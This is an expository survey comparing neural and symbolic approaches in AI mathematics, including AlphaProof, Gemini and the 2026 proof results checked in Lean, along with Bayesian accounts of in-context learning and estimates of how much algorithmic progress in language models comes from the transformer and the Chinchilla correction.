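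AlphaProof solved three of the five other problems. It works in Lean, a programming language and proof checker whose small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. People usually build Lean proofs from tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, one tactic might introduce p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, a key step in proving that there is always a prime larger than n.

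*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof adapts the design of DeepMind's game-playing programs. A transformer with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search tries the most promising tactics in Lean. If a proof splits into several parts that all need proving, the estimate depends on the part that needs the most steps.

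AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. After that it learned mostly by trial and error. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Even a bad translation was useful, because it was still a definite statement to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, the system generated many variants and trained on those. On two sets of test problems, this training raised the share solved by 15 percentage points over a long search alone.

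AlphaProof had two practical disadvantages at the olympiad. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the computation took days.

### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini model with a mode called Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it had met the gold-medal standard, which about 8% of contestants reach. The model scored 35 out of 42 points within the normal time limit, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*, and explored several possible solutions in parallel before settling on an answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that a model from OpenAI had the same score and solved the same five problems.

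Supporters of neural networks saw this result as close to a repeat of Sutton's bitter lesson. DeepMind had dropped the proof checker, the geometry engine and the human translators, and its score went up. The result also weakened the view that a network needs explicit rules of inference to produce a long, rigorous proof.

Supporters of symbolic methods could point out that Lean had guaranteed AlphaProof's answers were correct, while people had to mark Gemini's. The comparison between the two years is also imperfect, because the problems were different and the language models had improved. Formal methods still worked well in 2025, when Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems, but Gemini reached the same score without them.

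### The mathematics results of 2026

By 2026, the most advanced systems were using symbolic tools again, in a different role. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company proved that the standard equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, all powered by the same language model, worked together for part of the 88-hour effort. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another, and they sent 2.7 million messages on this problem.

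OpenAI's researchers gave the agents some direction. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some for a proof and others for a disproof. When a smaller team of agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best ideas from one group to another.

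OpenAI does not say how much the agents relied on code. Anthropic gives more detail about a project aimed at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Its Claude model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran 2,400 commands and made thousands of numerical checks. The project produced a new bound but not a proof. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a Lean proof of the hypothesis. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* reports that more than 175,000 of the proof's modules passed formal checks, including those by two independent verifiers.

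The October 2026 result on 3-SAT involved even less human direction, since an internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations of true and false to try. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. Many computer scientists had believed this impossible. A neural network had produced an explicit, step-by-step procedure for a logic problem, the kind of procedure symbolic AI was built on.

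Since AlphaProof, control has shifted from a fixed search program to the neural network. AlphaProof's search program called the network at each step, and the network's training came mainly from Lean's proof-checking results. In the 2026 systems, the network controls when to write code and what to calculate. On Navier–Stokes, the agents produced their argument first, and OpenAI then used another model, GPT-6 Astra, to put it into Lean, which took 17 more hours.

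Lean confirms that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that it is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In a large batch of OpenAI results, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

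The Lean proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof and found differences such as a bound that uses four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean code. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem but deny that it verifies the written argument. For the 3-SAT paper, language models compared the two versions, according to a passage quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

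These results also weaken the common argument for symbolic methods that people can understand them. Every step of a formal proof can be explicit while the proof as a whole remains obscure. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

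### Does a proof checker make a system hybrid?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for combining neural and symbolic methods since 2001. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he gives as his reason that neural networks learn well but generalize poorly, while symbolic systems generalize well but learn poorly. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus argue that scaling alone will not be enough.

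In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus counts AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and any language model that runs code as neural-symbolic hybrids. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its source code, which leaked in 2026, contained a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points, much of it in if-then form. Marcus concludes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic.

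His critics think this makes the term too broad. In a Hacker News thread started by NotInOurNames, one commenter said that a Python tool is not part of the machine that learns, just as a person who uses Python does not become a symbolic system. Another accused Marcus of retreating from claiming that language models are the wrong approach to claiming only that they work better with a code interpreter. The if-then statements are also weak evidence, since almost every large program has them, including those that train pure neural networks.

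Other researchers object to building hybrids. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Scientific American article first published in Nature in November 2025, quotes Sutton as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". LeCun has called the approach incompatible with how neural networks learn. But most members of the main American AI association who answered a survey in 2025 thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

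Good evidence supports hybrids where data is scarce. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system that used a neural network to recognize objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether one was behind another. She told Scientific American that a neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needed a tenth as many, and it still reached 92% with a hundredth as many.

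A language model with a proof checker is best described as a hybrid system, though the model inside it is still a neural network. Marcus is right that developers rely on symbolic tools, and they have good reason to, because Lean catches errors that another language model might miss. His account of what caused the improvement is less convincing, because Python and Lean were already available when language models were failing at much easier mathematics, and the tools changed far less after that than the models did. OpenAI also began its effort because a new model had done much better on its tests, not because it had a new proof checker. A fair test would compare old and new models with the same tools, then without them.

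### Is learning from a prompt a form of Bayesian inference?

None of these language models contains an explicit Bayesian network. But transformers can learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning, and some researchers think this involves something like Bayes' rule.

Suppose a prompt lists messages, each labelled "yes" or "no". The prior probability is 90% that "yes" means "this is spam" and 10% that it means "this mentions a prize". One of the messages, a school's invitation to its prize-giving, is labelled "yes". If 5% of labels are mistakes, that label is 19 times as likely under the second meaning, so the probability of the second meaning rises to 68%. Another example of the same kind raises it to 98%. A Bayesian would predict the next label by averaging the answers under both meanings, weighted by these probabilities.

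Training encourages a network to do the same. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Stanford proposed that a document usually has a consistent hidden topic or style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer it from what came before. A prompt of examples resembles a document whose hidden topic is the task. They trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned new tasks from examples in the prompt without being trained to do so.

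Small transformers can come very close to the exact Bayesian answer. In December 2025, Vishal Misra of Columbia University and colleagues tested them on problems with known posterior probabilities and too many variants to memorize. The transformers matched the correct probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit. Noah Hollmann and colleagues applied the idea in TabPFN, published in Nature in 2025. They trained a transformer on millions of artificial data tables, which act as its prior. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, the transformer predicts missing values in seconds and often does better than older methods that take hours to tune.

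Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a set of simple regression tasks. When the set was small, the models behaved like a Bayesian who believes no other tasks exist. When it was large enough, they solved new tasks that such a Bayesian would have ruled out. They then looked more like a Bayesian with a broader prior than the training data strictly justified.

Large language models do worse on a direct test of whether they are Bayesian. A Bayesian with no initial preference who sees 7 heads in 10 coin tosses predicts a 67% chance of heads on the next toss. If the Bayesian then generates more tosses from these predictions and treats them as real data, the prediction will go up in some runs and down in others, but its average across runs should stay at 67%. In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found that several large language models broke this rule in some of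 their tests, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a more realistic task. Language models had to work out a user's preferences from a series of flight choices, and most barely improved after the first choice. Training them to imitate an explicit Bayesian program helped a great deal, and some of the improvement carried over to hotel bookings and online shopping. Together, the experiments suggest that a transformer can learn to approximate Bayes' rule, but that ordinary training on text produces only a rough version.

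Explicit Bayesian methods are still common where data is limited and a measure of uncertainty matters. Pfizer and BioNTech used one to calculate how well their Covid-19 vaccine worked in its main trial. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban uses a Bayesian program, which Stuart Russell helped develop, to decide which combinations of seismic signals come from a real event. Engineers use Bayesian optimization to choose settings for neural networks, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo.

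### Whose predictions came true?

AlphaGo supports Newell and Simon's claim that solving hard problems takes selective search, but not the expert-system builders' assumption that people must supply the knowledge that guides the search. AlphaGeometry is the closest of these systems to what Minsky wanted, because its two parts use different representations and each solves problems the other cannot. AlphaProof fits Sutton's view better, because it improved with more search and training, and Lean provided the rules of logic but no guidance on finding a proof.

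The gold medals of 2025 are the best evidence for the connectionists' claim that a network can produce rule-governed behavior without built-in rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that training had led the network to implement a symbolic system. That reply would preserve their theory of the mind, but the theory would no longer give engineers a reason to build symbols in by hand.

The 2026 results support the connectionists' view of how to find a proof and the logicians' view of how to check one. Pearl was right that probability theory sets the standard for reasoning under uncertainty, and language models fall measurably short of that standard. But the leading general-purpose systems do not store their knowledge in Bayesian networks, the kind he designed.

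Neural networks have also reduced the work of writing knowledge down in formal language, work that held back Cyc and other symbolic projects for decades. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model had translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean code.

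## How much of the recent gain came from a few large ideas?

Since 2012, AI companies have greatly increased the compute they use to train neural networks, and researchers have found methods that achieve more with the same compute. Dario Amodei described a constant stream of such improvements, most of them small. But if one or two ideas produced most of the total gain in efficiency, progress may have been much more uneven than smooth curves make it appear.

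The usual measure of an algorithmic improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old method needs 600 units of compute to reach a score that a new one reaches with 200, the gain is 3. But the gain may depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function f(C) of the compute C used with the old method. A model trained with the new method on C ÷ f(C) units performs as well as one trained with the old method on C units. A single number describes the gain only if f(C) is the same at every scale. An improvement for which f(C) is 3 for a small run and 300 for a large one is scale-dependent.

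### How a transformer differs from an LSTM

The biggest change of method in this period was from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the transformer. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps a summary of what it has read as a list of numbers, which it updates after each token. Learned gates control how much of the old summary to keep and how much new information to add.

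The list has a fixed length, so the network has to fit a text of any length into the same space, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out. Training is also slow, because each update needs the result of the one before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a computer therefore can't process the tokens of a text in parallel.

Researchers had already eased the memory problem by adding attention, which lets a network look back at earlier tokens directly. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. For each token, their transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. After some rescaling, it turns the scores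 into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

The first token then takes in an average of the other tokens' values, using these weights. In "The chicken did not cross the road because it was tired", suppose "tired" gives "chicken" a score of 2 and "road" a score of 0, and ignore the other words. Since e² is 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so most of what "tired" takes in comes from "chicken".

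A computer can make all these comparisons at once, and the first word of a long passage is only one step away from the last. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so doubling a passage from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the number of pairs from one million to four million.

The smaller of Vaswani and colleagues' two models scored higher than the best earlier system on a standard English-to-German translation test, using about a twenty-third of the training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, compared transformers with LSTMs on ordinary text. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage equally well but fell behind on the later ones, as one would expect if their summaries were losing information.

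### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of how much better methods have become. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a fixed text. They covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then fitted a formula in which loss falls as models get bigger, as data increases and as time passes:

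loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

"Effective" means the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the date, and the growth of that factor is the estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate comes to slightly more than 14 halvings, or about a 22,000-fold gain. The compute used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so even on this estimate compute contributed more than methods did.

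Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, and they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold, between any two models in their data. They estimated that the transformer brought a gain of only 7.2-fold (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to about two years of average progress. On this account, the transformer was a large step within a broadly steady trend.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula treats all developers as having equally good methods in any given year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that a developer's own technology can change the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61.

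This matters because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If a company with excellent methods can beat its rivals using little data, and so doesn't collect more, the formula will underestimate how useful data is and attribute too much progress to the passage of time. If the companies with the best methods also collect the most data, the errors are reversed.

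Whitfill argued that Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of progress because their fit put the exponent β, which measures how quickly more data reduces loss, at about 0.04. Experiments that held the method fixed put it at about 0.37. By a rough calculation, this difference would make their estimated rate about nine times too high, and correcting it would change a halving every 8 months to one every six years. Whitfill called this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. In his simulations, selection made a true rate of 45% a year appear as 16.5% in one case and 93% in another.

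His suggested remedy was to run experiments in which the researchers themselves set the method and the compute.

### Testing old and new methods side by side

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, starting with ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one part of the model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

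| Newer practice | Gain over the older one |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A better rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67× |
| A different way of encoding word order | 1.44× |
| A different formula for the units' output | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05× |

These gains did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four parts of the transformer at once and measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, although multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold that multiplication predicted. Even with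 generous estimates from other research for what they had not tested, they could explain only about a 76-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

Adding up a long list of small improvements can overstate the total gain. Ten separate 1.2-fold savings should multiply to about sixfold, but a developer who combines them may get much less.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each type of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how fast loss fell as compute grew. They first subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. What remained shrank in proportion to compute raised to a small negative power:

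- LSTM: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.067)
- Transformer with 2017 parts: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.089)
- Modern transformer: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

The difference between exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 compounds as compute grows. To match the improvement a modern transformer gets from ten times more compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times more, because 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) is about 24. The transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the many refinements since 2017 brought a small gain that hardly depends on scale.

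### The Chinchilla correction

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent improvement, which involved no new design at all. The compute needed to train a transformer is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper recommended spending most of any increase on a bigger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the two should grow equally. For a tenfold increase in compute, the recommendations are:

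| | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| DeepMind | 3.2× | 3.2× |

DeepMind tested its rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on about four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

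The correction matters more for larger training runs, because the old rule gets further from the best balance as compute increases. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the new rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at the typical scale of notable models in 2023, and 18 at 10^24 FLOP. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and it is unclear how many did.

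Chinchilla used about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now often train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Two changes, 88% of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and arrived at a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Since gains multiply, the fair way to divide up the credit is by logarithms:

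| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88%. Most of the last row is a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. That figure comes from other research. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could account for the gap.

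The estimate's weak point is that it extrapolates the LSTM curve across about five powers of ten to reach 2023, from experiments that took three days on eight GPUs. Even with the curves fixed to the results at 10^16 FLOP, making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or 35,860-fold. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in each case, so the conclusion that progress was concentrated is much more reliable than the total. However, nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs as developers have tuned transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between them.

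The comparison also uses an old LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same training compute. The comparison therefore shows that the recurrent networks of 2017 scaled badly, not that all recurrent networks do.

Many commentaries quote larger figures because they rely on an earlier version of the paper. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from Gundlach's own laboratory, puts the share of the two large changes at 91% for the larger training runs of 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a total gain of 21,400-fold by 2025, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 6,930-fold by 2023.

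### How one old jump can look like steady progress

Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a gain of about 7 times, while Gundlach and colleagues credited it with a gain of 352 times. The estimates differ mainly because Ho and colleagues used a formula that treats the transformer's advantage as nearly fixed and attributes most of the later gains to the passage of time. If the advantage grows with compute, the gains from a single invention can look like years of steady progress.

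Suppose that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.35, which lies between the values implied by the 2017 and modern exponents. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The advantage then grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or 1.64, which is 64% a year. Starting from the 77-fold advantage that they estimate for 2017, and assuming that nobody invents anything afterwards, the figures are:

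| Year | Compute (2017 = 1) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a 2017 transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1 | 77× | 1× |
| 2019 | 17 | 207× | 1× |
| 2021 | 283 | 556× | 1× |
| 2023 | 4,750 | 1,490× | 1× |

Methods appear to improve exponentially when the baseline is the LSTM, with the compute requirement halving every 17 months, but show no improvement when the baseline is the 2017 transformer. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the second shows that research has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models, whose measured gain grows about 63% a year against LSTMs but stays at twofold against ordinary transformers.

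The gain from better methods therefore depends on how much compute is available, so the gains from methods and compute can't simply be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would give. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence with an extreme case, in which ability equals compute multiplied by either methods or compute, whichever is lower. If methods are at 100 and compute is at 10, ability is 100, and raising methods to 1,000 adds nothing until compute rises too.

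Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concludes in his February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter replied that the data behind it include many transformers of different dates and sizes. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the statistics should in principle show that. But later models nearly always used more compute as well, so the data are barely enough to separate the two effects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated progress from benchmark scores instead of loss, also had too few models of widely differing size to test for scale-dependence.

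An idea whose value depends on scale can also be hard to recognise early. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Other methods might look useless in a small test but prove valuable in a run that few people can afford.

### Better methods or better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that better data accounts for most recent progress. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger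 collection that included much artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, similar to what the benchmarks test. Millidge based his claim on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data.

In September 2026 two researchers published a similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on the combinations and gave them ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7 compared with the 2019 recipe. On a logarithmic scale, the data gain is about two-thirds of the sum of the two. As in Gundlach's ablations, the gains did not simply multiply. Using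 both together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over the six years, which is much less than 12.0 × 3.7.

The two experiments cover different changes, so this result need not contradict the idea that a change of design produced most of the gain. The oldest recipe in the 2026 experiment was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The researchers also searched for the best balance of model size and data in every case, so no model had the error that Chinchilla corrected. Their experiment therefore leaves out both of Gundlach and colleagues' large changes. It covers only refinements to the transformer, which produced only a few-fold gain in both experiments.

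Most likely, a new design mattered most when the transformer replaced the LSTM, and data has mattered more since then. The evidence for the claim about data is weaker. Careful selection of text helps small models a lot because they have limited capacity, but the benefit may fade in larger ones. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute, leaving the data unfiltered worked best.

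The choice of tests matters too. In the September experiment, models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did worse on English multiple-choice questions than models trained on an older collection of web pages. Those questions barely test skills such as reading a patent. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, mainly from Wikipedia, where training on material that resembles exam questions would help much less.

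The 3.7-fold figure may also understate the value of recipes. Large training runs fail in ways that small ones do not, for example when updates to the weights suddenly become enormous. A change that prevents this brings almost no benefit in a small experiment, but it can determine whether a large run works.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, divides the improvements since the first transformers into five groups:

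- Changes to the core learning method, which he guesses are worth about tenfold in total since 2018, apart from the transformer itself
- Techniques that let models handle long texts, which he thinks are important but cannot put a number on
- Engineering that makes better use of particular chips
- Better data, including material written by paid experts and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one
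- Changes that do not fit on a scale of efficiency, such as reinforcement learning and the ability to process images

He checked his guesses against nanochat, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to be cheap to train. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this division:

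| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5× | 25% |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |

The factors multiply to 600, but this only weakly supports Byrnes's account. The hardware figure comes from a measured price trend, and he chose the other three to make up the remaining factor of 100. His account is therefore possible, but many other divisions would fit equally well.

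It does make slow improvement in core methods look believable. A fivefold gain over seven years is about 26% a year. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that the current rate was about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. He was describing the present rather than the whole period, but Byrnes still doubts the figure.

Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, but they are so hard to connect that the share of their power it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the figure to 60%. The company could record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, although it has only avoided wasting the new chips, which already count as growth in compute. Figures collected by another commenter fit this explanation. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical power in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later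 years, so years of hard engineering produced less than a twofold gain.

The same commenter listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including some from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they had tried to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023. The concentration they found may not continue. After reading the comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for core methods from 3–5x to about 10x.

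### How wide are the estimates?

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, has since reviewed the evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The central estimates in the studies he compares range from about threefold to 20-fold a year, and their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He warns that this guess could easily change.

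A common way to estimate how fast AI methods are improving is to compare the compute of two equally capable models, but this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, methods would improve about 240-million-fold in a year.

Ho accepts that Whitfill's criticism could be devastating and thinks Gundlach and colleagues are probably right that scale-dependence matters, though he calls their extrapolation heroic. He doubts that scale-dependence explains everything, because AI abilities improved during the year before his review without much growth in training compute. A gain that depends on growing compute cannot account for that improvement, but better data might.

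However, part of the gain from data comes from compute used to train other models. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT while using 3% of the compute. DistilBERT learned from BERT, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it does less to improve the best models.

Compute still appears to account for most of the progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes that progress mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from methods that developers share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the science for governments, still repeats a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. That estimate reasonably describes how quickly the compute needed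 to match older models has fallen, but it is weak evidence of how often researchers have good new ideas.

### What the measurements leave out

The largest omission is reinforcement learning after pretraining, the method behind reasoning models. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and the September 2026 comparison of recipes and data all exclude it. Developers publish little about the compute they use for this stage, so outsiders struggle to estimate how fast it is improving. Ho's review cites one estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some mathematics and science benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. These models also cost more to run because they write much more before answering, and a measure based on training compute doesn't include that cost.

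Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is also scale-dependent. A model that almost never answers correctly earns almost no rewards, so it has little to learn from. A small model from 2019 would therefore have gained little from reinforcement learning. If so, the reasoning model is like the transformer, whose value also depended on large amounts of compute. Nobody has yet measured f(C) for reinforcement learning, and doing so would be difficult because the result depends on all the earlier training.

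Mixture-of-experts models may be a third large, scale-dependent idea since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that these models give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate a gain that grows with compute. One estimates sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. Either estimate would be enough to add mixture-of-experts to the other two ideas.

Another limit of the compute-equivalent gain is that it assumes the old method would reach the same performance with enough compute. If the old method levels off first, f(C) is undefined. A model trained only to predict text may never produce a long, original proof, however much compute it gets. In that case, the gain from reinforcement learning could not be expressed as a factor and compared with the transformer's 352.

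## Do measured abilities jump when methods change?

A jump could show up in test scores as well as in efficiency. If a new method produces a jump, the best score on a long-running test should depart from its earlier trend at about the time the method arrives. We can check this in the records for image recognition, chess and Go, although the image recognition record is very short.

### AlexNet, chess and Go

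In the ImageNet contest, the best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011, to 25.8%, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also measures the jump on two other scales, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

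| Scale | Size of the jump | Size if the best 2011 error had been 27% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 3 years | 8 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 10 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 6 years | 14 years |

The last column is hypothetical. Only two earlier contests set the trend, so a difference of 1.2 points in one of them could have turned a modest jump into one that AI Impacts would call substantial.

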